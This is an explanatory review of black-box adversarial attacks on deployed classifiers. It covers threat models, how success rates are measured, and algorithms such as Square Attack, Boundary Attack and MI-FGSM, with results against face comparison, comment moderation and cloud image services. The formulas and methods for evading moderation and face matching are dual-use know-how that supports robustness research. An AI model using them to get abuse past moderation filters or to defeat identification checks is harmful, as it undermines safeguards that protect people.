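# Non-targeted black-box attacks on commercial face recognition and text classification: threat models and results

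## What a black-box attack on a deployed classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as a photograph to a person or a comment to "abusive" or "harmless". An adversarial attack deliberately alters an input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, usually with changes that people barely notice, if at all. Researchers first studied such attacks on models on their own computers, where they could read every parameter. Companies, however, sell face recognition and comment moderation as online services, where a customer sends a photograph or a text and gets back a score or a decision. Such a service is a black-box target because outsiders can see its inputs and outputs but not the model's parameters, architecture (the layout of the neural network) or training data.

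An attack is non-targeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if only one particular wrong answer, chosen in advance, does. For example, someone who does not want to be identified from a holiday photograph needs only a non-targeted attack, because it does not matter to them whether the service returns a stranger's name or no name at all. Which answers count as wrong depends on how the service turns the input into a decision.

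### From a photograph to a match

Amazon Rekognition, a face-matching service from AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing business), compares two photographs in four steps. It locates the face in each photograph, cuts out the head and turns it upright, converts each crop into a list of numbers, and compares the two lists to produce a similarity score from 0 to 100.

Researchers call the finding, aligning and cropping of the face the "front end", and the list of numbers an "embedding". Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe the usual front end as a detector that finds the face and estimates five landmarks on it, followed by a program that shifts, rotates and scales the picture to align the landmarks with a fixed template, and crops it. Many recognition models receive only the resulting square of 112 by 112 pixels, so an alteration to the original picture affects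 them only if it remains after these steps.

Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, an engineer collects many pairs of photographs of different people and finds a value that only a small share of the pairs exceed. That share is the false accept rate.

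Commercial services differ in how they present the score and who sets the threshold. AWS leaves the threshold to the customer and gives 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for sorting photo collections. ZOLOZ, a face comparison service from Alibaba Cloud, returns both a score and a same-person verdict, with a default threshold set for one false recognition in 100,000. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* describes a score from 0 to 1 and a threshold the customer can configure.

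None of these numbers carries over from one model to another, as Face++, a Chinese face recognition platform, tells its customers. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated thresholds for four research networks at a false accept rate of 1% on aligned faces, and got 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467. A pair of photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.28 would be a match for the first two networks but not for the other two.

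### From a comment to a decision

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation as a function that outputs 1 if a text is harmful under a given policy and 0 otherwise. Deployed systems first compute scores, then derive the 1 or 0 from them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the moderation model that OpenAI built for its own products. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns the text into an internal representation, from which the model predicts whether the text falls into each of eight categories, such as hate, harassment or violence.

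The service has since grown to thirteen categories, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the model, so customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. For the same reason, the results of a test of such a service may no longer hold a year later.

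### The two goals, formally

Let f be the whole system, x an input, y its true label and x′ the altered input. A non-targeted attack succeeds if

f(x′) ≠ y

and a targeted attack succeeds if

f(x′) = t

for a label t, different from y, that the attacker fixed beforehand. In both cases x′ has to stay close to x. For images, the usual rule is a perturbation budget ε on the size of the difference, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common way of measuring size, it means that no pixel value may change by more than ε.

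In an ordinary image classifier, every targeted success is also a non-targeted success, because an image that gets the label "dog" no longer has the label "cat". The non-targeted goal is easier because more outcomes satisfy it, a reason given in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

In face recognition, a non-targeted attack is called dodging and alters a photograph so that it no longer matches the person it shows, while a targeted attack, called impersonation, makes it match a chosen other person. A toy example with three-number embeddings (real ones usually have hundreds) shows how the two differ. Anna's stored photograph has the embedding (1, 0, 0), Berta's has (0, 1, 0), and the match threshold is 0.50. Anna submits a new photograph of herself, first unaltered and then with two different alterations.

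| Anna's new photograph | Embedding | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Berta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0 | Matches Anna |
| Alteration 1 | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.36 | 0.48 | Matches nobody: dodging succeeds, impersonation fails |
| Alteration 2 | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.60 | 0.64 | Matches both: impersonation succeeds, dodging fails |

The last row could not occur in an ordinary classifier, which gives each input only one label. A face service compares a picture with each stored photograph separately, so one picture can match two of them. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) generated impersonation images with earlier methods and found that most of those that succeeded against a black-box model failed to dodge. Published impersonation rates are therefore poor evidence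 about dodging. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) concludes that privacy tools need a dodging test.

With a two-class text classifier, targeted and non-targeted attacks have the same goal because there is only one wrong label. Suppose a classifier gives an abusive comment a probability of 0.86 of being abusive and 0.14 of being harmless, and chooses the label with the higher probability. An alteration that lowers the first probability to 0.41 necessarily raises the second to 0.59, so the classifier labels the comment harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) makes the same argument for spam filters and malware detectors.

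The equivalence holds only for an output with two values. A moderation service may score comments in many categories, with a customer flagging anything above 0.5. Suppose a comment scores 0.82 for harassment and 0.30 for violence, and after an alteration it scores 0.40 and 0.55. A study that counts category labels would record a success because the harassment flag is gone, while one that counts blocked comments would record a failure because the violence score keeps the overall flag up. Test sets also usually contain harmless comments, and f(x′) ≠ y includes those that the classifier now calls abusive, even though such errors don't help someone trying to get abuse past a moderator.

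### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, may change and may observe, and what resources the attacker has. A limit on changes to pixel values suits an attacker who can edit a digital photograph before uploading it, but not one who walks past a camera. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing face recognition, therefore treats small changes across the whole image separately from large changes confined to glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask. It also distinguishes attacks that compute a new alteration for every photograph from attacks that compute one that works on many.

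Unlike small changes to an image's pixels, a change to even one letter of a text is visible. Studies of text therefore limit the number of changed characters or words and try to keep the meaning the same for readers. In an example from Markov and colleagues, replacing "film" with "movie" in "a short and moving film" can change a sentiment classifier's answer.

The remaining parts concern what the attacker can learn about the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic account and sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers along four axes.

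| Axis | Settings, from least to most help for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Query access | No interactive queries; interactive queries |
| Feedback | Label only; scores for the top few labels; scores for all labels |
| Quality of auxiliary data | No overlap with the target's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

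Auxiliary data means the examples the attacker has at the start. Access to free pretrained models is a secondary difference between threat models, since using one amounts to borrowing its training data.

Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of the 24 cells in their grid. They found only one attack, by Ilyas and others, in the column where the attacker sees just the top few scores, although they consider this the most likely situation for someone attacking a commercial service. They also found no attack that assumes plenty of data with only partial or no overlap with the target's, which is roughly what anyone can gather from the internet.

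The taxonomy was made for image classifiers and needs some adapting for faces and comments. A moderation service that returns thirteen scores gives full score feedback. Face comparison is harder to classify because the same model can give different users different feedback. A developer with a Rekognition account sees the similarity score, while a customer of a bank that uses Rekognition learns only whether the login worked, which is label-only feedback. By default, AWS returns only faces with a similarity of at least 80, so unless the developer changes that setting, they would stop seeing the score once a dodging attack pushed it below 80.

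The four axes leave out the match threshold and the front end, both of which matter for faces. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that attack success fell by up to 78% when the target used a different face detector from the one the attacker assumed.

### Transfer, query and hybrid attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered input without using the target. The attacker takes a surrogate model, whose parameters are open to inspection, and computes which small changes to the input would push the surrogate's output furthest in the wrong direction. For dodging, Zhou and colleagues maximise the squared distance between the embeddings of the altered and original photographs. They first scale the embeddings to length 1, so the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), and maximising it is the same as minimising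 the cosine similarity. The attacker then sends the altered input to the target, which may make the same error as the surrogate. This depends on how alike the two models are, so attackers often compute the change against several surrogates at once. In the face systems that Tong and colleagues tested, a surrogate with the target's architecture helped considerably more than one with the target's training data.

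A query attack needs no surrogate. With score feedback, the attacker sends slightly different versions of the input, notes which ones lower the score for the correct answer, and moves in that direction. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the slope, which a transfer attacker would compute from the surrogate. Other query attacks skip the estimate and keep any random change that helps. Label-only feedback is much less informative, because most small changes don't alter the label. Attackers usually handle this by starting from an input that already gets a wrong answer and moving it step by step towards the original, checking at each step that the answer is still wrong. Query attacks adapt to the actual target, including its front end, but they require many queries, which the service can count, charge for or cut off.

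Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries to the target. In one version, the attacker uses the surrogate to find a promising starting point or set of search directions, then completes the attack by querying the target. In the other, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the target's responses so that it behaves more like the target, then computes the alteration on the improved surrogate. When Suya and colleagues used surrogates to choose starting points for a standard query attack on an image benchmark, the average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, and every attack still succeeded.

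### Why "black-box" is not a threat model

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the target, but researchers have used the term for quite different situations. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues describe a basic attacker who can query the target and receives a probability for every class, although they also study a harder setting with only the top few. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) ties the term to transfer, in which the attacker alters the photograph without knowing the target model and relies on different models making the same errors. Many face privacy papers use the term more narrowly still, for tests in which researchers take four well-known recognition networks, compute the alteration on three and test it on the fourth. Parlayıcı and colleagues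 re-examine this protocol, in which the "unknown" target is a public research network without a company's front end.

Results from these situations are not comparable. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that received full scores, which are also black-box, succeeded almost every time. A claim that black-box attacks break a commercial service, or fail to, is not very informative unless readers know how many queries the attacker could make, what the service returned, and what models and data the attacker had.

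### What a success rate measures

Studies use different denominators to calculate the attack success rate. Suppose a service flags 800 of 1,000 abusive comments before anyone alters them and 300 afterward, all of them among the original 800. One study could report that 700 of the 1,000 altered comments got through, a success rate of 70%, although an attack that changed nothing would score 20% by this method. Another could exclude the 200 comments that the service missed before the alteration and report 500 of 800, or 62.5%. A third could report that detection fell by 50 percentage points.

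Clean errors, the mistakes a system makes on unaltered inputs, therefore set a minimum for any non-targeted success rate that includes them. Suya and colleagues found that studies conventionally attack only inputs that the model first classified correctly. A study that does otherwise should at least give the clean accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues do. Their classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was right on 77.2% of unaltered images, so a non-targeted test on unfiltered images would show a 22.8% success rate before any image was altered.

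Errors that occur without any attacker are probably a bigger problem for text than for faces. AWS reports a test of Rekognition on sharp, well-lit identity photographs at a threshold of 95, in which the lowest true match rate for any of six demographic groups was 99.97%. About three genuine pairs in 10,000 failed to match in that group, though blurred or badly lit pictures would do worse. Moderation is a harder task. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how well the scores separate violations from everything else and is 1 for a perfect result. The area is 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These are not error rates, but they are low enough that the service could misjudge many comments without any attacker.

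The threshold also affects success rates. A stricter one makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, and it rejects more genuine pairs even when nobody is attacking. An altered photograph that scores 88 against its owner dodges a service with a threshold of 95 but not one with a threshold of 80. In the example of Anna and Berta, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.62 would turn the second alteration into a successful dodge, and lowering it to 0.35 would turn the first into a failed one. This matters when applying laboratory results to products. Face privacy papers commonly aim for a false accept rate of 1%, a thousand times the ZOLOZ default. Other things being equal, dodging should be easier at the commercial setting than at the academic one, though the models and test photographs differ too much to tell by how much.

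The detector finds no face in some attacked photographs, so the system never compares them. Parlayıcı and colleagues count these as successful dodges because a system cannot match a face it cannot find. That is fair for a search engine that indexes holiday pictures. A login system would more likely ask for another photograph, so researchers studying that setting would have reason to count the same picture as a failure or leave it out.

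## Laboratory image benchmarks as the point of comparison

Most of the very high success rates in the black-box literature come from attacks on public image classifiers that researchers run on their own computers. In the standard test, a researcher downloads a trained network, picks test images that the network labels correctly, and gives the attack program access only to the network's outputs. The images usually come from CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The set of labels is fixed, and the attacker knows it.

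The test also sets a perturbation budget. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a common choice for ImageNet is ε = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Query attacks usually get 10,000 queries per image and fail if the image still has its correct label after that. Some papers set stricter limits. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) stops at 1,000 queries, and *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, allows pixel changes of 4/255, less than a third of the common budget.

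The methods described next date from 2017 to 2019. Their original figures are outdated, but current papers still build on these methods or compare against them.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

With score feedback, an attacker can estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score for the correct label changes fastest. The obvious way is to nudge each pixel value up and down and compare the two scores, but for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels that takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudge all the pixels at once, in random directions, and average the results:

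ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σᵢ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise the same size as the image, σ is a small number (0.001 in their tests), P(y | ·) is the probability that the target returns for label y, and m is the number of patterns. A pattern has a positive weight in the sum if adding it to the image raises the probability and subtracting it lowers the probability, and zero weight if it makes no difference. The sum points roughly along the true gradient, and computing it takes 2m queries.

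In a non-targeted attack, y is the correct label and the attacker steps against the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η · sign(ĝ))

Taking the sign makes every pixel value move up or down by the same small amount η. The operation Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attacker repeats both steps until the label changes.

Ilyas and colleagues published results only for the targeted version of their attack, which is harder. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps at 50 queries each. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports non-targeted results for Bandits, a 2019 successor that saves queries by reusing gradient information from earlier steps and by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. With the same ε and a cap of 10,000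 queries, Bandits succeeded on 96.6% of images against the network Inception-v3 (957 queries on average), 98.6% against ResNet-50 (727) and 98.0% against VGG-16 (394).

### Random search

Square Attack, proposed by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses no gradient. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position and resets the shift inside it, again to plus or minus ε for each colour channel. The target model scores the new image, and the attack keeps the square only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has shrunk. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and later ones are smaller. The search stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

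On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, the attack failed on 0.3% of images against Inception-v3 and on none against ResNet-50 or VGG-16. It took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries, respectively. The median against VGG-16 was 1, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images, without any search.

Much of the efficiency comes from using squares. When the researchers changed the same number of pixels but scattered them over the image, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. They attribute the difference to the way networks of this type pass small square filters over the image, since a solid square completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. Part of the method's success therefore depends on how the target processes images, even though the attacker never examines its internals.

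### Following the boundary with labels only

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start their Boundary Attack from an image of pure random noise that already gets a wrong label. Each step has two parts:

1. Move a little in a random direction while keeping the same distance from the original photograph, and check that the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, move slightly towards the original and check again.

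The program rejects any move that brings back the correct label. It adjusts its step size so that about half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, which indicates that the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat at that scale. The noise gradually turns into a close copy of the original, and the attack ends when it can make no further progress.

The attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, so without a limit on the change, its success rate would be a meaningless 100%. Brendel and colleagues therefore report how close the final image is to the original. On 250 ImageNet images, the median squared change per pixel value against ResNet-50 was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between the results of two well-known attacks that use the model's gradients (0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷). The attack used about 1.2 million queries per image to get this close, but needed far fewer to make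 the change hardly visible to people.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, gets more information from each label. The attacker takes an image just on the wrong side of the boundary, submits a batch of slightly altered copies, and gives each copy a weight of +1 if its label is still wrong and −1 if it is correct. Averaging the alterations with these weights estimates the direction that leads away from the boundary, much as the formula above does with probabilities. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then repeatedly halves the line between the new image and the original to find a boundary point closer to the original. Label-only attacks have kept improving since. *ADBA* (2024) reports beating four earlier ones on six ImageNet models.

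The previous section's 20% success rate for label-only attacks comes from a discussion of targeted attacks. Label-only attacks should succeed more often when any wrong label counts as a success.

### Momentum and transfer

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in transfer attacks. An attack that takes one large step along the surrogate's gradient often fails even on the surrogate. Taking ten small steps fools the surrogate almost every time, but the resulting image is less likely to fool other models because it exploits errors specific to the surrogate.

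Their method, MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), takes small steps but remembers where it has been heading:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

J is the surrogate's loss, which is high when the surrogate gives the correct label y a low probability. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. μ sets how much of the accumulated direction carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 the method uses only the current gradient, and at μ = 1, the value that gave the best transfer, it adds up all the gradients so far. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the total change can't exceed the budget.

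Dong and colleagues tested a ten-step momentum attack with ε = 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images that all the tested models labelled correctly. Adversarial images computed on Inception-v3 fooled the related network Inception-v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the one-step attack and 22.8% for the ten-step attack without momentum. When they averaged the raw outputs of three surrogate networks, the success rate against a fourth, held-out network rose to between 69.6% and 87.9%, depending on which network they held out.

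Success rates were much lower against networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training data includes attacked images with correct labels. With a single ordinary surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled these networks between 7.8% and 26.1% of the time. With six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, the range was 23.3% to 40.3%. Momentum remains a standard part of these attacks, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) lists MI-FGSM among the typical attacks of its kind.

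### Results from 2025 and 2026

Score-based attacks have little room left to improve on ordinary models. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares its own attack, RIBA, with two attacks from 2019. For each image, RIBA trains a very small network to predict how well an alteration would work from those it has already tried. It then uses these predictions to refine its next attempt without using any queries. The table gives the non-targeted success rate and the median number of queries among successes, with a cap of 10,000 queries, ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.05 on ImageNet.

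| Attack | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.8%, 116 queries | 84.8%, 1,021 queries | 80.4%, 690 queries |
| Square Attack | 100%, 67 queries | 99.6%, 31 queries | 99.9%, 102 queries |
| RIBA | 100%, 50 queries | 99.2%, 66 queries | 100%, 79 queries |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a type of network that became common only after Square Attack appeared. The stripes that work well on older designs are less effective on it, but the attack still fails on only one image in a thousand. RIBA's lead on this model also depends on which statistic is used, because it needs more queries on average than Square Attack (311 versus 204).

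Adversarial training greatly reduces RIBA's success rate. Against one of the most robust public CIFAR-10 models, with the same ε of 8/255, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images. A strong attack with full access to the model's parameters and up to 10,000 steps also succeeded on 18. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model's robustness, rather than the lack of access, limited RIBA.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), the largest recent test of transfer attacks, supports the same conclusion. The study used nine non-targeted attacks and 181 models, some ordinary and some "defended", meaning built to resist attack. The budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The next table shows the average share of wrong answers, including those on images that the target would have got wrong without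 an attack.

| Target models | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attacks computed on ordinary surrogates barely affected defended targets, adding 2.5 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Attacks computed on defended surrogates did more damage. The best combination on CIFAR-10, an attack derived from MI-FGSM with a defended surrogate, raised the error from 12.3% to 29.5%. It therefore succeeded on at least about 20% of the images that the targets had originally classified correctly.

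Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underestimated the threat to defended models by using only ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack added 3.7 times as much error when the attacker could also use defended surrogates. The attacker must guess whether the target is defended, since a defended surrogate is usually the wrong choice against an ordinary model. But when they modelled this choice as a game between attacker and defender, knowing the target's type in advance improved the attacker's result by at most about one percentage point.

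### Equal knowledge and equal running time

Papers that propose an attack normally show it beating older ones, but the comparison is often uneven. For example, ODS-RGF uses surrogate models to choose its search directions, and its inventors reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. In the hybrid test from the previous section, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried a transfer attack on every image, then ran Square Attack only on those where the transfer had failed.

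| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The ranking reversed, and the older method did better by a factor of ten. This comparison was probably targeted, because 2,317 queries is far more than the 31 to 197 that Square Attack averaged in its original non-targeted test. We can therefore infer little about non-targeted attacks from the absolute numbers, but the lesson about baselines applies to both kinds of attack.

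Another of their experiments covers services that return scores for only the top few labels. In a targeted test where the attacker saw just the top score, a label-only attack, which ignores scores, mostly beat their adapted Square Attack. Partial scores are hard to use in a targeted attack because the label the attacker wants may not appear in the list. A non-targeted attacker rarely has this problem, since the correct label stays at the top until the attack succeeds and its score is visible throughout. Suya and colleagues note that attacks designed for full scores can therefore be applied directly. The shortage of research on partial scores, described in the previous section, thus matters less for non-targeted attacks than for targeted ones.

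Researchers have usually compared transfer attacks, which have no queries to count, by giving every method the same number of steps, typically ten for non-targeted attacks. Suya's team object that attackers care about how often an attack works in the time they have, not how many steps it takes, and a step can take much longer in one method than in another. In a targeted test on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM had a slightly lower success rate than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it was nearly twice as fast. When both ran for 30 minutes per batch of five images, MIDI-FGSM had the higher success rate. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, and it still took less time than a third method needed for the customary 40 steps.

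Running the attack for more steps doesn't always help, and the attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The attack fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off. In a non-targeted test against an adversarially trained model, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end. A researcher who knows the target's answers can pick the best stopping point afterwards, which isn't possible for someone with a single attempt at a real service.

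Running time also matters for query attacks. With label-only feedback, an attack based on Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose each query, did better than the simpler RayS attack when both had few queries. RayS did much better when the two were compared by computing time. The stronger attack therefore depends on whether the service limits queries or the attacker is short of computing power.

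### What a commercial service may change

Brendel and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai and found them harder to attack than ImageNet networks. Several features of the laboratory test could make real services look weaker than they are.

Non-targeted attacks succeed unusually easily on ImageNet because its 1,000 classes include many similar ones. Changing the label from "tabby" to "tiger cat", for example, counts as a success. Face comparison and two-label comment classification have no such similar classes, so the attacker has to cross the decision threshold however far away it is.

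Laboratory targets also return exact scores for every label. Google Cloud Vision instead returns a list of varying length from an unpublished set of labels, with confidence scores that don't behave like probabilities. A service can also distort its scores deliberately. One defence tested in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* multiplies the model's raw outputs by a random factor between 0.5 and 10 before reporting them. The top label stays the same, but the reported confidence varies randomly, which can hide the tiny differences that gradient estimation relies on.

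Queries are free in the laboratory but not on commercial services, although the cost may matter less than it seems. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that price, the original Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would have cost about $2,900 per image, while Square Attack's average of 73 would have cost 18 cents. Price alone wouldn't stop an efficient attack that gets useful scores, but a service might stop one by blocking any account that sends dozens of nearly identical pictures.

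Transfer tests rest on a different assumption, that the surrogate and the target learned from the same data. Dong's team attacked networks trained on ImageNet, using surrogates also trained on ImageNet, and all of them used the same 1,000 labels. A company trains its model on private data, often with a different set of labels. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that transfer attacks are significantly less successful without this overlap. A laboratory network also receives the altered pixels exactly as the attacker computed them, while a commercial service may compress, resize or crop the image first.

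## Altered pictures sent to cloud image services

Cloud companies sell ready-made image labelling services that take a customer's photograph and return a list of labels with confidence scores. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent altered pictures to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud to test how well laboratory transfer attacks work on such services. On average, the services misclassified between 6% and 23% of the pictures. Other studies of the same companies' image services report rates of 80% or even 100%. Those studies used different attacks, but they also set different limits on the alterations and counted successes differently.

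### The transfer test

Mao and colleagues gave the attacker modest resources for training surrogates. The surrogates for labelling objects learned ten ImageNet classes from about 500 pictures each. The surrogates for telling men's faces from women's learned from 10,000 photographs in Adience, a public collection of face pictures. This second task doesn't involve identifying people, so it is weak evidence about the face comparison services that some of the same vendors sell.

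The team then varied the choices open to an attacker. They used ResNet surrogates of three depths, with or without pretraining on the whole of ImageNet, and trained them on plain pictures, on randomly distorted ones, or with attacked pictures mixed in. Combined with nine attack algorithms, these choices give 3 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 162 settings. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 surrogates add 18 more, for a total of 180. Each setting altered the same 200 seed images per task (20 from each object class, or 100 men and 100 women), which gives 36,000 altered images per task.

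The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. That is about 1.6 times the 16/255 that Dong and colleagues allowed in their laboratory transfer tests. Mao and colleagues, who call their experiment a stress test, concede that people can see some mild noise.

### When a cloud answer counts as wrong

Cloud services return several labels per picture from their own vocabularies, so it isn't obvious which answers are wrong. When Mao and colleagues sent AWS a picture of a baseball, it returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are right, but a rule that checks only the top label against "baseball" would record an error. For a handwritten zero, AWS returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but never "zero".

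To deal with the mismatched labels, the researchers manually listed the labels from each service's answers to the unaltered pictures that fit each class. In Mao and colleagues' slides for the study, the list for "baseball" includes "Baseball Glove", "Team Sport" and "Athlete". To deal with several labels per answer, the researchers ignored every label below a confidence cut-off. They used unaltered pictures to choose cut-offs that removed as many weak guesses as possible without losing much accuracy. The cut-off was 50% for Google and AWS, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores.

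Let P be the service's answer, a set of labels l with scores s. Let M be the list for the correct class and σ the cut-off. The answer counts as correct if

there is a pair (l, s) in P with l ∈ M and s > σ

and the attack succeeds only if there is no such pair. The following invented answers to an altered baseball picture show how the rule works with a cut-off of 50%.

| Answer | Listed labels above 50% | Result |
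|---|---|---|
| Sphere 88%, Team Sport 61%, Baseball 34% | Team Sport | Attack fails |
| Cat 91%, Baseball 72% | Baseball | Attack fails |
| Sphere 88%, Baseball 43%, Athlete 38% | None | Attack succeeds |

With a cut-off of 10%, the third attack would fail too. The lists of acceptable labels matter just as much, because success is harder when a list includes a broad label such as "Athlete" and easier when it omits an acceptable one. Since the results depend on these choices and on only ten classes, Mao and colleagues discourage using them to rank the vendors.

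### Average success rates

The table gives the average non-targeted success rate over the 162 ResNet settings. This is the rate an inexperienced attacker could expect when picking a setting at random. Google does not offer gender classification.

| Service | Objects | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
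| Alibaba | 6.4% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Half of the face pictures show women, so the overall error rates on gender are 9.3% for Baidu, 3.2% for AWS and about 6.6% for Alibaba. Baidu and AWS made errors on gender less than half as often as on objects, while Alibaba made them about equally often on both.

These rates divide misclassified pictures by pictures sent, so they include errors the services would have made on the unaltered pictures. AWS and Alibaba can't have made many such errors, because their rates are so low. It is harder to tell for Google and Baidu, but Mao and colleagues describe the four services' accuracy on unaltered pictures as similar, which suggests that such errors were rare on all four.

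Their regression splits the success rates into contributions from the service, the surrogate and the algorithm. It puts DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, about 5 percentage points below the average. That implies success rates of roughly 2% on AWS and 1% on Alibaba, but 18% on Google and 14% on Baidu. Such small changes rarely transfer, so part of the error on Google and Baidu may have had nothing to do with the attack. These rates are rough estimates, since the regression assumes that an algorithm has the same effect on every service.

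### Which laboratory findings held

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier laboratory work.

| Laboratory finding | On the cloud services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than many-step attacks, and attacks that minimize the change transfer worst | Held |
| Non-targeted attacks transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Held in part |
| A larger limit on the change to any one pixel greatly improves transfer | Held in part |
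| Simpler surrogates work better | Failed |
| VGG surrogates transfer well and others hardly at all | Failed |
| Transfer improves when the surrogate's raw output for the wrong label leads by more | Failed |

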